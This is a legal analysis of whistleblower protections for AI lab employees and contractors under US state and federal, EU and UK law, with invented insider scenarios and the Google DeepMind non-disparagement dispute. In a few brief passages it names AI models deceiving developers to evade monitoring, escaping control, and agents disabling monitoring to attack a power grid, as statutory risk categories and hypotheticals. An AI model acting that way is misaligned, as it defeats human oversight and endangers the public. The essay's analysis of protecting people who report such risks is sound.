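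The Dodd-Frank Act also applies to private companies and offers double back pay, but it protects only people who reported to the SEC before their employer retaliated, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). An engineer who told only her manager and was fired the next day would not be covered.

Neither act protects a warning just because it concerns danger. If a lab tells investors that its safeguards stop nearly all attempts to misuse a model, while its own tests show that they stop half, an employee who reports this to the SEC has a good claim to protection. If the lab had told investors nothing about the safeguards, the claim would be much weaker.

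### The general laws of California and New York

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024) applies to every industry. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. They can report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in unlawful activity or whose relatives have blown the whistle. It applies even when reporting problems is part of someone's job, so a safety tester in California does not face the "duty speech" objection that employers can raise in some other states.

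For AI staff, the main weakness of section 1102.5 is that it covers only lawbreaking and only employees. It also leaves employers free to act against people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a lab could call much of the evidence about a model a trade secret.

New York's general law is broader. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects anyone who reasonably believes that the employer has broken the law or that its conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers former employees and self-employed contractors as well as current employees. Everyone covered can report to a supervisor or to almost any public body, including a member of Congress.

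However, New York whistleblowers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence, or if the supervisor already knows and will not act. If they suffer retaliation, they can sue and ask a jury for their job back, lost wages and other compensation, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully. If their claim had no basis, a court may order them to pay the employer's legal fees.

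OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so many of the people who know most about frontier models have to rely on California law instead.

### Which companies must follow SB 53?

SB 53 fills some of the gaps in section 1102.5. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened the experts who wrote the California report on frontier AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the new bill a "very light-touch approach" to putting the experts' recommendations into law. SB 53's whistleblower chapter took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025).

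AGORA's copy of the enacted law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A research subsidiary such as Google DeepMind can therefore qualify as large even if its own revenue is low.

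All frontier developers must respect the whistleblower rights, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and set up an anonymous internal channel.

Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders have to infer which ones qualify. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is now out of date. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, from July 2026, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies subject to an Illinois law with the same two thresholds. Google and Meta earn far more than the $500 million threshold and have very probably passed the computing threshold too. Illinois and New York have laws that apply from January 2027, and they plan to publish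 lists of the large developers that register under them, which should reduce the guesswork.

### Who can report a lawful danger?

SB 53 goes further than section 1102.5 by protecting some reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law. This protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury caused by losing control of a model, and certain thefts of model weights. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

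The number of people this definition covers is unclear. LawAI points out that everyone in information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of weights, so a broad reading could include a large share of a lab's staff. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, probably in a case brought by someone who has already lost their job.

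The danger must also be large and of a listed kind. Besides crossing SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must do at least one of the following in a single incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
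- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave out some serious harms. If a criminal gang directs a model to shut down hospital computers and hundreds of patients die, the attack falls outside the list unless the model also evaded control, because the model acted under human oversight. LawAI adds that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events without meeting the single-incident rule. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a covered employee who fears a lawful military use of a model cannot rely on it for protection.

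A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from such a risk. The statute does not require a particular probability. This helps an evaluator who cannot honestly estimate one, but it also prevents her from knowing in advance whether a court will find her belief reasonable. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting, and notes that New York's general law has no comparable death threshold and can apply to significant harm to one person.

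The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 refers to "foundation models" of any size, whereas the law's transparency rules apply only to models above the computing threshold. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the developer's smaller models.

### Recipients and contracts

California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to the press or the public, even in an emergency. The law does not define "federal authority," and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress.

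LawAI is partly right to criticise the outside channels for lacking guarantees of confidentiality. SB 53 lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts these reports from public records requests. But the attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security, and the statute does not expressly forbid including the employee's name.

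SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from giving a protected report. OpenAI's old rule required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. A rule like that would now be hard to defend if a covered employee challenged it. Protection for former employees is less clear, because SB 53 does not mention them, although exit agreements were the main cause of the dispute at OpenAI. New York's statute expressly includes them.

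SB 53's ban on retaliation is awkwardly written. Read literally, it forbids a policy or contract that retaliates against a covered employee, but not an ordinary dismissal. A company's lawyers might argue for this reading, but they are unlikely to succeed, because later parts of the chapter were plainly written on the assumption that employees can sue over retaliation, and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally.

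### The anonymous internal channel

Large developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" that lets covered employees report anonymously. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

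These rules make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning and give directors less excuse for not knowing about it. The channel comes close to part of the second principle in the Right to Warn letter, but the letter called for anonymity that staff could verify. SB 53 does not specify who should run the channel or forbid a company from investigating who sent a report. If only a few dozen people count as covered employees, the company may be able to guess who it was.

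An employee needs only a sincere belief to use the channel, but SB 53 protects the employee from retaliation only if that belief was also reasonable. Someone who makes an honest but unreasonable report and is later identified may therefore have no retaliation claim, even though they used the channel properly.

### What can an employee recover?

A covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order against retaliation while the case continues. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up, and the order stays in effect during an appeal. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must justify its action. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees.

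Lawyers disagree about whether the employee can also recover damages. Regulatory Oversight (2025) reads SB 53 as limiting relief to injunctions and legal fees, while LawAI expects damages to be available. The whistleblower chapter does not mention damages, but its remedies add to those in other California laws, so LawAI's reading is stronger when the employee reported lawbreaking. It is less clear what an employee could recover after reporting a danger that breaks no law, because section 1102.5 does not cover such reports.

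The civil penalty has the same problem. Section 1102.5 sets a maximum of $10,000 per violation, which goes to the employee, and SB 53 did not raise it. By the pay figures Ganz and Koch cite, that is less than a median Anthropic engineer earns in a week. It is also 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for publishing a misleading safety statement, but at most $10,000 per violation for punishing the employee who reported it. A lawsuit that recovered lost equity would cost a lab much more, if the courts allow one.

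### How transparency duties create reportable facts

SB 53's transparency duties may help insiders more than its whistleblower chapter does. A company that breaches one of these duties breaks state law, and section 1102.5 already protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government. This protection extends to employees whom the whistleblower chapter does not cover. LawAI considers this SB 53's major success.

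SB 53 now forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also tell the truth about whether it follows its own safety framework. An engineer who knows that such a statement is false can therefore point to the rule it breaks. Before 2026, a lab that described its safeguards too favourably might have faced a consumer protection case, but an employee would have needed a lawyer to explain which law the company had broken.

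Other lapses become reportable in the same way. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its published framework or releases a new frontier model without summarising its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments for models it uses internally.

An employee can still be unprotected if they report an incident before the lab's own reporting deadline has passed. Suppose a lab discovers a critical safety incident on 1 March. It generally has 15 days to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so an ordinary employee who calls the attorney general on 5 March cannot rely on a missed deadline for protection. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab has only 24 hours, and the employee could report a missed deadline on 3 March.

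The duties also leave companies a lot of freedom. A statement does not break the rule if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A lab can black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, as long as it describes what it removed and why. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. An employee who thinks the new framework is reckless may therefore have no violation to report, even if their argument is strong.

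### The New York and Illinois frontier laws

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says an earlier version protected employees and contractors. Section 740 already protects workers in New York who report lawbreaking or serious danger, which limits the loss. Once the RAISE Act becomes enforceable in January 2027, its rules will add to the violations they can report. For example, labs will have to disclose a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

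Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and the first to require annual audits by an independent third party. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Its whistleblower section copies much of SB 53, including the definition of a covered employee and the anonymous channel, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients.

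The new Illinois act gives employees no right to sue, so they would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. That law is broader because it protects employees in any job who in good faith report a "substantial and specific danger" to a government agency or a supervisor.

The Illinois legislature also added a clause to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new AI act. The Whistleblower Act's general clauses on lawbreaking and danger specify who must receive a report, but this one does not. As written, it might protect an employee who tells a newspaper about a violation, which would be unusual in American law. A court could equally decide that the legislature meant to protect only disclosures to the usual recipients.

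### Three invented insiders

Imagine three people who work in San Francisco for the same large frontier developer.

The first is an evaluator who tests whether a new model can help people make biological weapons. In several trials the model gives expert-level help. The company's published report summarises her other tests but leaves this one out. She is almost certainly a covered employee, and she has reasonable cause to suspect that the company has broken its duty to summarise its results. She can tell her manager, use the anonymous channel or go straight to the attorney general. She keeps her protection even if a colleague had found a flaw in the test and rightly discarded the result, as long as her belief was reasonable on the facts she had. She could also report the danger itself if she reasonably believed that it met SB 53's definition. She would lose SB 53's protection if she sent the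 results to a journalist.

An engineer in the same company runs the software that assigns computing jobs. He learns that the company plans to let thousands of AI agents work for weeks with internet access, under monitoring that he thinks they could disable. He fears the agents could escape and attack a power grid. The company is following its framework, has told no lies and has broken no law. His fear may fit SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, but he probably isn't a covered employee, and section 1102.5 does not apply without a suspected violation. He could argue that SB 53 covers him because keeping the agents under control is part of his job, but if a court disagreed, neither law would protect him.

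In New York, section 740 would probably protect the engineer once he had told a supervisor and allowed time for a response. In Illinois, the general Whistleblower Act would probably protect him if he acted in good faith. In California, he could sue for wrongful dismissal against public policy, but that policy would have to come from a constitution, statute or regulation. A lawyer might advise him to look for some breach of SB 53 and report that instead, in which case the attorney general would receive a complaint about paperwork rather than his concern about the power grid.

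A self-employed contractor who helped with the biological tests made the same discovery as the evaluator. Her evidence is just as good, but neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 ordinarily protects her, so the lab could stop giving her work. If she had worked full-time for the lab for a long time, she might persuade a court that she was really an employee. Workers supplied by a staffing agency may have a better argument, because section 1102.5 treats some client companies as employers. In New York, section 740 would cover her as a self-employed contractor.

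If the lab were a listed company and had also misled its shareholders about the tests, federal law might protect an outside tester who worked for a contracting firm. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. A self-employed tester would have a harder time relying on that decision.

### The argument for narrow coverage

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted a narrower SB 53. They argued that the state already had robust whistleblower law and should not rewrite it for one industry. They also wanted a clear line between protected and unprotected reports. Unlike a standard based on lawbreaking, "substantial danger" does not provide one. They said people could interpret the term differently because researchers who experiment with new technology often disagree about what is risky. The Assembly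 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces their letter and lists the removal of contractors from the bill among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

Their point about clarity is fair, and a company that cannot tell which reports the law protects may struggle to manage its staff. But SB 53's definition of a covered employee is unclear too. They also overstated existing protection in their letter. They claimed that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health, but the act's main whistleblower provision concerns fraud. The California law they cited on unsafe working conditions would not obviously cover reports about a model that endangers people outside the workplace.

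A better argument for giving the right only to risk staff is that they understand the evidence. LawAI accepts that their reports are likely to be better informed. Officials with little technical expertise could waste time on false alarms from other staff. But this argument does not justify leaving out contractors who run the same tests as employees. False alarms are also not especially harmful under SB 53, because the reports go to managers and officials rather than to the public.

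Anthropic supported SB 53 and counted "clear whistleblower protections" among its benefits. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credited the bill with recognising that AI staff need a secure channel and notice of their rights, though she thought its protections fell short. Both views are reasonable. SB 53 gave some employees a right to report dangers that break no law, which section 1102.5 had not given them, but New York had already given workers in every industry a broader right.

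### Enforcement so far

Protection from retaliation does not ensure that anyone will act on a report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change what it is doing. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. If a danger breaks no law, a covered employee could therefore make a protected report about it to officials who can do little except pass the report on.

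Attorney General Rob Bonta has been adding expertise, and in February 2026 he said he was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office was then investigating sexual images made by xAI's chatbot Grok, a very different problem from catastrophic risk.

That same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the early accusations under the law. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that SB 53 requires little more than that a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing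 state law.

Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 was a much larger step. He accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies, and SB 53 penalises a similar breach, in which a large developer ignores its published framework. But the suit concerns the company's conduct towards the public, so it may not show how well the whistleblower chapter works. Devin Kim's case against xAI won't settle that question either, because Kim lost his job in September 2025, before the chapter took effect.

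From January 2027, the attorney general must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the disclosures from covered employees that his office has reviewed. The information will be anonymous and aggregated, and he must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a company's trade secrets. Because the state has so few frontier developers, the early reports may contain little more than the number of disclosures.

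## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom protect AI insiders?

European Union law, like section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. But it covers many more people than the California law, and it sometimes protects those who go to the press. British law covers fewer people than EU law but also protects reports of dangers when no law has been broken. Both matter to the American labs because they sell their models across Europe and employ researchers there.

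### Whom the EU directive protects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. An engineer in Paris would therefore sue under French law, which may protect her more than the directive requires but not less.

The directive applies to people who learn of a breach through their work. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of subcontractors and suppliers. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. The ban on retaliation extends to people who helped the whistleblower, colleagues and relatives whom the company might punish instead, and businesses the whistleblower owns or works for. If the founder of a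 small testing firm reported a lab, the lab could not lawfully retaliate by cancelling the firm's contract. Ganz and Koch want American legislators to adopt coverage close to this.

The directive is more restrictive about what people may report. A report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive lists, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or the security of computer networks. Conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules counts as a breach even if it complies with their wording. People can also report attempts to hide a breach, and breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

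Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that it falls within the directive's scope. An engineer who misreads a log can easily meet the first condition, even though the information is wrong. The second is harder to meet for someone who does not know which EU laws apply to AI, which is partly why member states must make free, independent advice available.

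### Channels and deadlines

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel that keeps the whistleblower's identity confidential, and an impartial person to follow up on reports. The company has seven days to acknowledge a report, and then three months to explain what it has done or plans to do. Member states must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the problem and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation. But an employee can go straight to a public authority and keep full protection, whereas New York's general law usually requires her to tell a supervisor first.

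Public authorities must also acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six if they can justify the delay. An authority that lacks the power to deal with a report must forward it to an authority that can and tell the whistleblower. A person who reports to the wrong authority therefore faces less risk than under a law that protects reports to only one agency.

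Each member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. People who report anonymously and are later identified are still protected from retaliation if they met the other conditions.

### When can a whistleblower go public?

The directive protects public disclosure in three situations. In the first, the whistleblower has already reported to an authority, not just to a manager, and the authority did not take appropriate action before its deadline. In the second, the whistleblower reasonably believes that the breach may put the public interest in imminent or obvious danger, for example in an emergency or when the damage could be irreversible. In the third, the whistleblower reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company or someone may destroy the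 evidence.

This comes close to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, which has little support in American law. The reference to irreversible damage also addresses the concern that three months is too long to wait when a lab plans to release a model next week. But the danger must come from a breach. Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade would not have qualified, because he did not accuse anyone of breaking a law.

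People who meet the directive's conditions are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing trade secrets if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An employee who published a model's full instructions for making a weapon would struggle to show that this was necessary if describing the failed test would have been enough. The directive leaves national rules on classified information in place and does not excuse separate crimes, such as hacking, committed to get the evidence.

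### The reversed burden of proof

Whistleblowers often lose retaliation cases because they cannot prove what their managers were thinking. Under the directive, they have to prove only that they made a report or public disclosure and then suffered harm at work. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds".

Suppose an engineer reports a breach in March and receives a bad performance review in September. The directive presumes that the review was retaliation, so she does not have to find an email that connects the two. The company has to produce evidence that her work was poor, which it should have if the review was honest. The directive sets no time limit on this presumption, whereas Ganz and Koch proposed a limit of 90 days for American law.

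The directive discourages people from abusing this presumption by requiring reasonable grounds for the report and penalties for anyone who knowingly reports false information.

The EU's whistleblower directive defines retaliation broadly to include bad references, blacklisting across an industry, damage to someone's reputation on social media and failure to renew a temporary contract. Employees cannot sign away the directive's protection, even by agreeing in advance to private arbitration. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers included a waiver of whistleblower claims and compulsory arbitration, but neither term could have removed that protection from an employee in the EU.

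### The AI Act joins the list

The EU adopted the directive before it had a law on AI. It later passed the AI Act, a general law on AI systems and models. *Article 87*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of a one-sentence provision in the Act, states that the directive applies to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

This protection began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had warned that the directive would not automatically cover reports of AI Act breaches before then, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Some whistleblowers were already protected because the facts they reported also suggested a breach of privacy, consumer or product safety law. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the directive already covered the AI Act because the Act was itself a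 product safety law. That argument may still matter to someone who suffered retaliation for a report made before 2 August.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, delayed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not change Article 87 or the Act's general starting date, so whistleblower protection began on schedule, before some of the rules whose breaches people might want to report. Until the high-risk rules apply, an employee who finds that a hiring tool rejects qualified women may have to look for a breach of some other EU law.

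Frontier labs already have duties under the Act. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* explains that companies offering general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Companies offering the most advanced models must also manage large-scale risks, including misuse in cyberattacks or for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

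The duty to manage large-scale risks is probably the most useful one for safety staff. If a lab finds that its model helps people make biological weapons and then does nothing, it may well be breaching this duty, and its employees can then report the breach as well as the danger. The duty is less useful to employees whose company has assessed a risk, taken some precautions and accepted the remaining risk.

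### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is for people professionally connected to a company that provides general-purpose models, or certain AI systems that the Office supervises. Pingen says these people include contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies.

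Users can write in any official EU language, attach documents, and withhold their names. The tool's secure inbox lets them follow the case and answer investigators' questions anonymously, though the contents of a report may still reveal who wrote it.

The AI Office has promised to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to tell the whistleblower within fourteen working days whether it can handle the case. It should then explain within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done. According to AIWI, only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on drafting the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral judge, and it admits that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

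People outside the industry have fewer options. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but it requires complainants to identify themselves and excludes complaints about the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate route for complaints about those duties. For an individual who knows that a frontier lab has neglected them, the Commission's whistleblower tool is the obvious choice.

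By early December 2026, the Commission appeared to have published no figures on how many reports the tool had received or on their outcomes. It is also unclear whether the Commission has the capacity to act on them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the EU's AI evaluation unit at 36 just before enforcement began, although a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the AI Office and national authorities.

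### What EU law leaves out

The AI Office accepts more kinds of report than the directive protects. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Office promises confidentiality to someone who reports a danger that breaches no EU law, but that person may have no claim under the directive if their employer identifies them. Member states can protect such reports in their own laws.

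The AI Act may also not cover dangers inside a lab. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. A lab could argue that it has not put a research prototype on the market if it never meant to sell it, like the more capable model in the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who reported the prototype might still have reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applied, but their protection would depend on an unsettled question.

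The largest gap for frontier AI concerns insiders who work outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, and the Office can act against her employer, but AIWI warns that she gets no EU protection against retaliation. American law does not fill the gap, because SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among its permitted recipients and the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers disclosures to American officials. She might have some protection if she also reported to the SEC and the same facts showed that the company had misled its investors. Otherwise, she depends on the AI Office to keep her identity secret. AIWI advises insiders to consult a lawyer before they contact the Office.

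### Protected disclosures in Britain

The United Kingdom left the EU before the directive's deadline and never adopted it. Its main whistleblowing rules are in the Employment Rights Act 1996. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a protected disclosure must contain information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure, including crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health and safety.

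For AI staff, danger to health and safety is the most important of these categories. The Act covers danger to any individual, even if no one has broken a law, and sets no minimum number of deaths. A worker who discovers that a model gives people dangerous medical advice can rely on this category, as can one who fears a pandemic.

The danger must already exist or be "likely", which makes forecasts harder to protect. In a 2003 case about a feared breach of law, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. If a tribunal applied the same reading to danger, a worker who put the chance of a deadly accident at 10% might not be protected. A lawyer could reply that exposing people to a 10% chance of death already endangers them. The worker must also disclose information, so an opinion about where AI is heading would not be enough.

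UK law makes it easiest for a worker to report to the employer, with stricter conditions for reporting to an outside body and stricter still for going to the press. Parliament and ministers have approved a list of outside bodies, including the Information Commissioner and the Health and Safety Executive. A worker who reports to one of them must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true and falls within that body's field. A worker who goes to the press must also act reasonably and not for personal gain. Usually, the worker must have already reported the matter or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes this last requirement for exceptionally serious failures.

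British whistleblowing law also covers breaches of foreign law. A Google DeepMind engineer in London can therefore make a protected disclosure by telling a manager that the company is breaking the EU's AI Act. If she sends the same report to the AI Office in Brussels, she probably has to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures, because the Office is not a British regulator.

Section 43J of the Act voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that the term would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. The rest of the term remains in force, which turned out to be important at Google DeepMind.

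### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She criticised Google despite a non-disparagement clause in her contract, which she said barred her, at least in principle, from doing so for the rest of her life.

That same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier in October over the military work, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. According to IBTimes UK, Kirsch says that he complained about the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. The EU directive would have entitled him to a reply within three months if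 his complaint concerned a breach it covers. British law protects workers who make disclosures but does not generally require employers to answer them.

After Liguori's interview, current staff in Britain checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji of the number 1984, a reference to George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post interviewed two of the employees and read a contract. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the Post's reporting, notes that the obligation in that contract continued after employment with no end date.

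Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed "the post-termination aspect" from the terms for new hires. Google also said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. A spokesperson added that staff had dedicated channels for raising concerns and that company policy forbade retaliation (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*).

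Existing employees kept the old clause, but Google promised not to enforce it after they leave. The promise has some value, since Google would look dishonest and might lose if it sued a former researcher after making it. But Google could withdraw the promise, and it did not cover people who criticised the company while they still worked there. New hires also face that restriction on criticism during their employment. The two employees who spoke to the Post wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Google did not say whether it would.

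Section 43J already stopped Google from using the clause against a protected disclosure, even though the clause did not mention such disclosures. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable and concluded that it was meant "to basically intimidate people". Nobody outside Google knows why its lawyers wrote the clause, but a void term can deter people who are unsure of the law, as OpenAI's did.

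The two resignations also show how much criticism section 43J leaves unprotected. Liguori said her company's military work made her ashamed to work there. A moral objection to contracts that may be lawful probably would not count as a protected disclosure on its own. Kirsch had a stronger case. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports his view that current models are "not robust enough" for military use and that Google seems to have little ability to track how the military uses them. If he gave facts to support this, he could argue that they showed a danger to people's lives, but he would still have had to meet the conditions for going to the press.

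A contract under EU law would have left much the same gap, because the directive also overrides secrecy only for reports it protects. Removing the lifelong ban from Google's existing contracts would let former staff argue about military AI in public without first working out whether their argument was a protected disclosure.

### The three insiders in Paris and London

Suppose the three invented insiders from San Francisco worked for the same company in Paris or London. In Paris, the evaluator who found that the model helps people make biological weapons could report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the company, a French authority or the AI Office, and could go to a journalist if she reasonably believed the breach posed an imminent danger. In London, she could tell her manager about the danger without identifying any breach, but would have to meet stricter conditions before going to the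 press. The engineer who fears that AI agents will escape would be better protected in London, where a reasonable belief that danger to life is likely is enough. In Paris, he would need grounds to think the company's plan broke the AI Act or defeated its purpose, and those would be hard to find if the agents ran on a model the company did not sell. The self-employed contractor would be better protected in Paris, because the directive covers her as fully as the evaluator and treats the loss of her contract as retaliation. In London, she would be protected only if a tribunal accepted that she was a "worker", which is unlikely if she runs an independent business with several clients.

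## What would the proposed federal law change?

The engineer in San Francisco who fears that AI agents will escape may have no protection today, because his company has broken no law and SB 53 probably does not treat him as a covered employee. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would give him a much stronger claim. It would be the first federal whistleblower law written for people who work with AI and would apply in every state.

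### What people could report

Under the bill, an "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could allow someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer could report that any contractor can download a lab's newest model, even if no law required better security. The technology must be roughly as capable as the best systems of its time, so a lapse that exposed an older but still dangerous model might not count.

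The bill also protects reports of an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. The term also covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill could therefore protect employees who report some dangers even when no one has broken the law.

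The bill would stop a company from punishing someone for reporting that it had failed to respond to a danger, but it would not require the company to respond. This wording might not protect the person who gives the first warning. If an evaluator tells her manager about a dangerous result on the day she finds it, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so its lawyers could argue that she reported a danger rather than a failure to deal with one. A court might well reject that argument, because accepting it would leave the employees who report soonest unprotected. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself, as it already does for federal civil servants.

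Breaches of state law do not count as AI violations. An employee who knew that a lab had published a false safety statement in breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California law or show that the statement also broke a federal rule, such as the ban on deceiving investors.

### Who could report, and to whom

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and its definition of an employer includes almost any business that pays people for work. Both the lab that built a diagnostic model and a hospital that used it would have to comply. The bill excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors.

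A researcher who tests a lab's model without pay might have no claim against the lab, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower. An employee of a testing firm could also have no claim against the lab if the lab pays the firm and the firm pays her.

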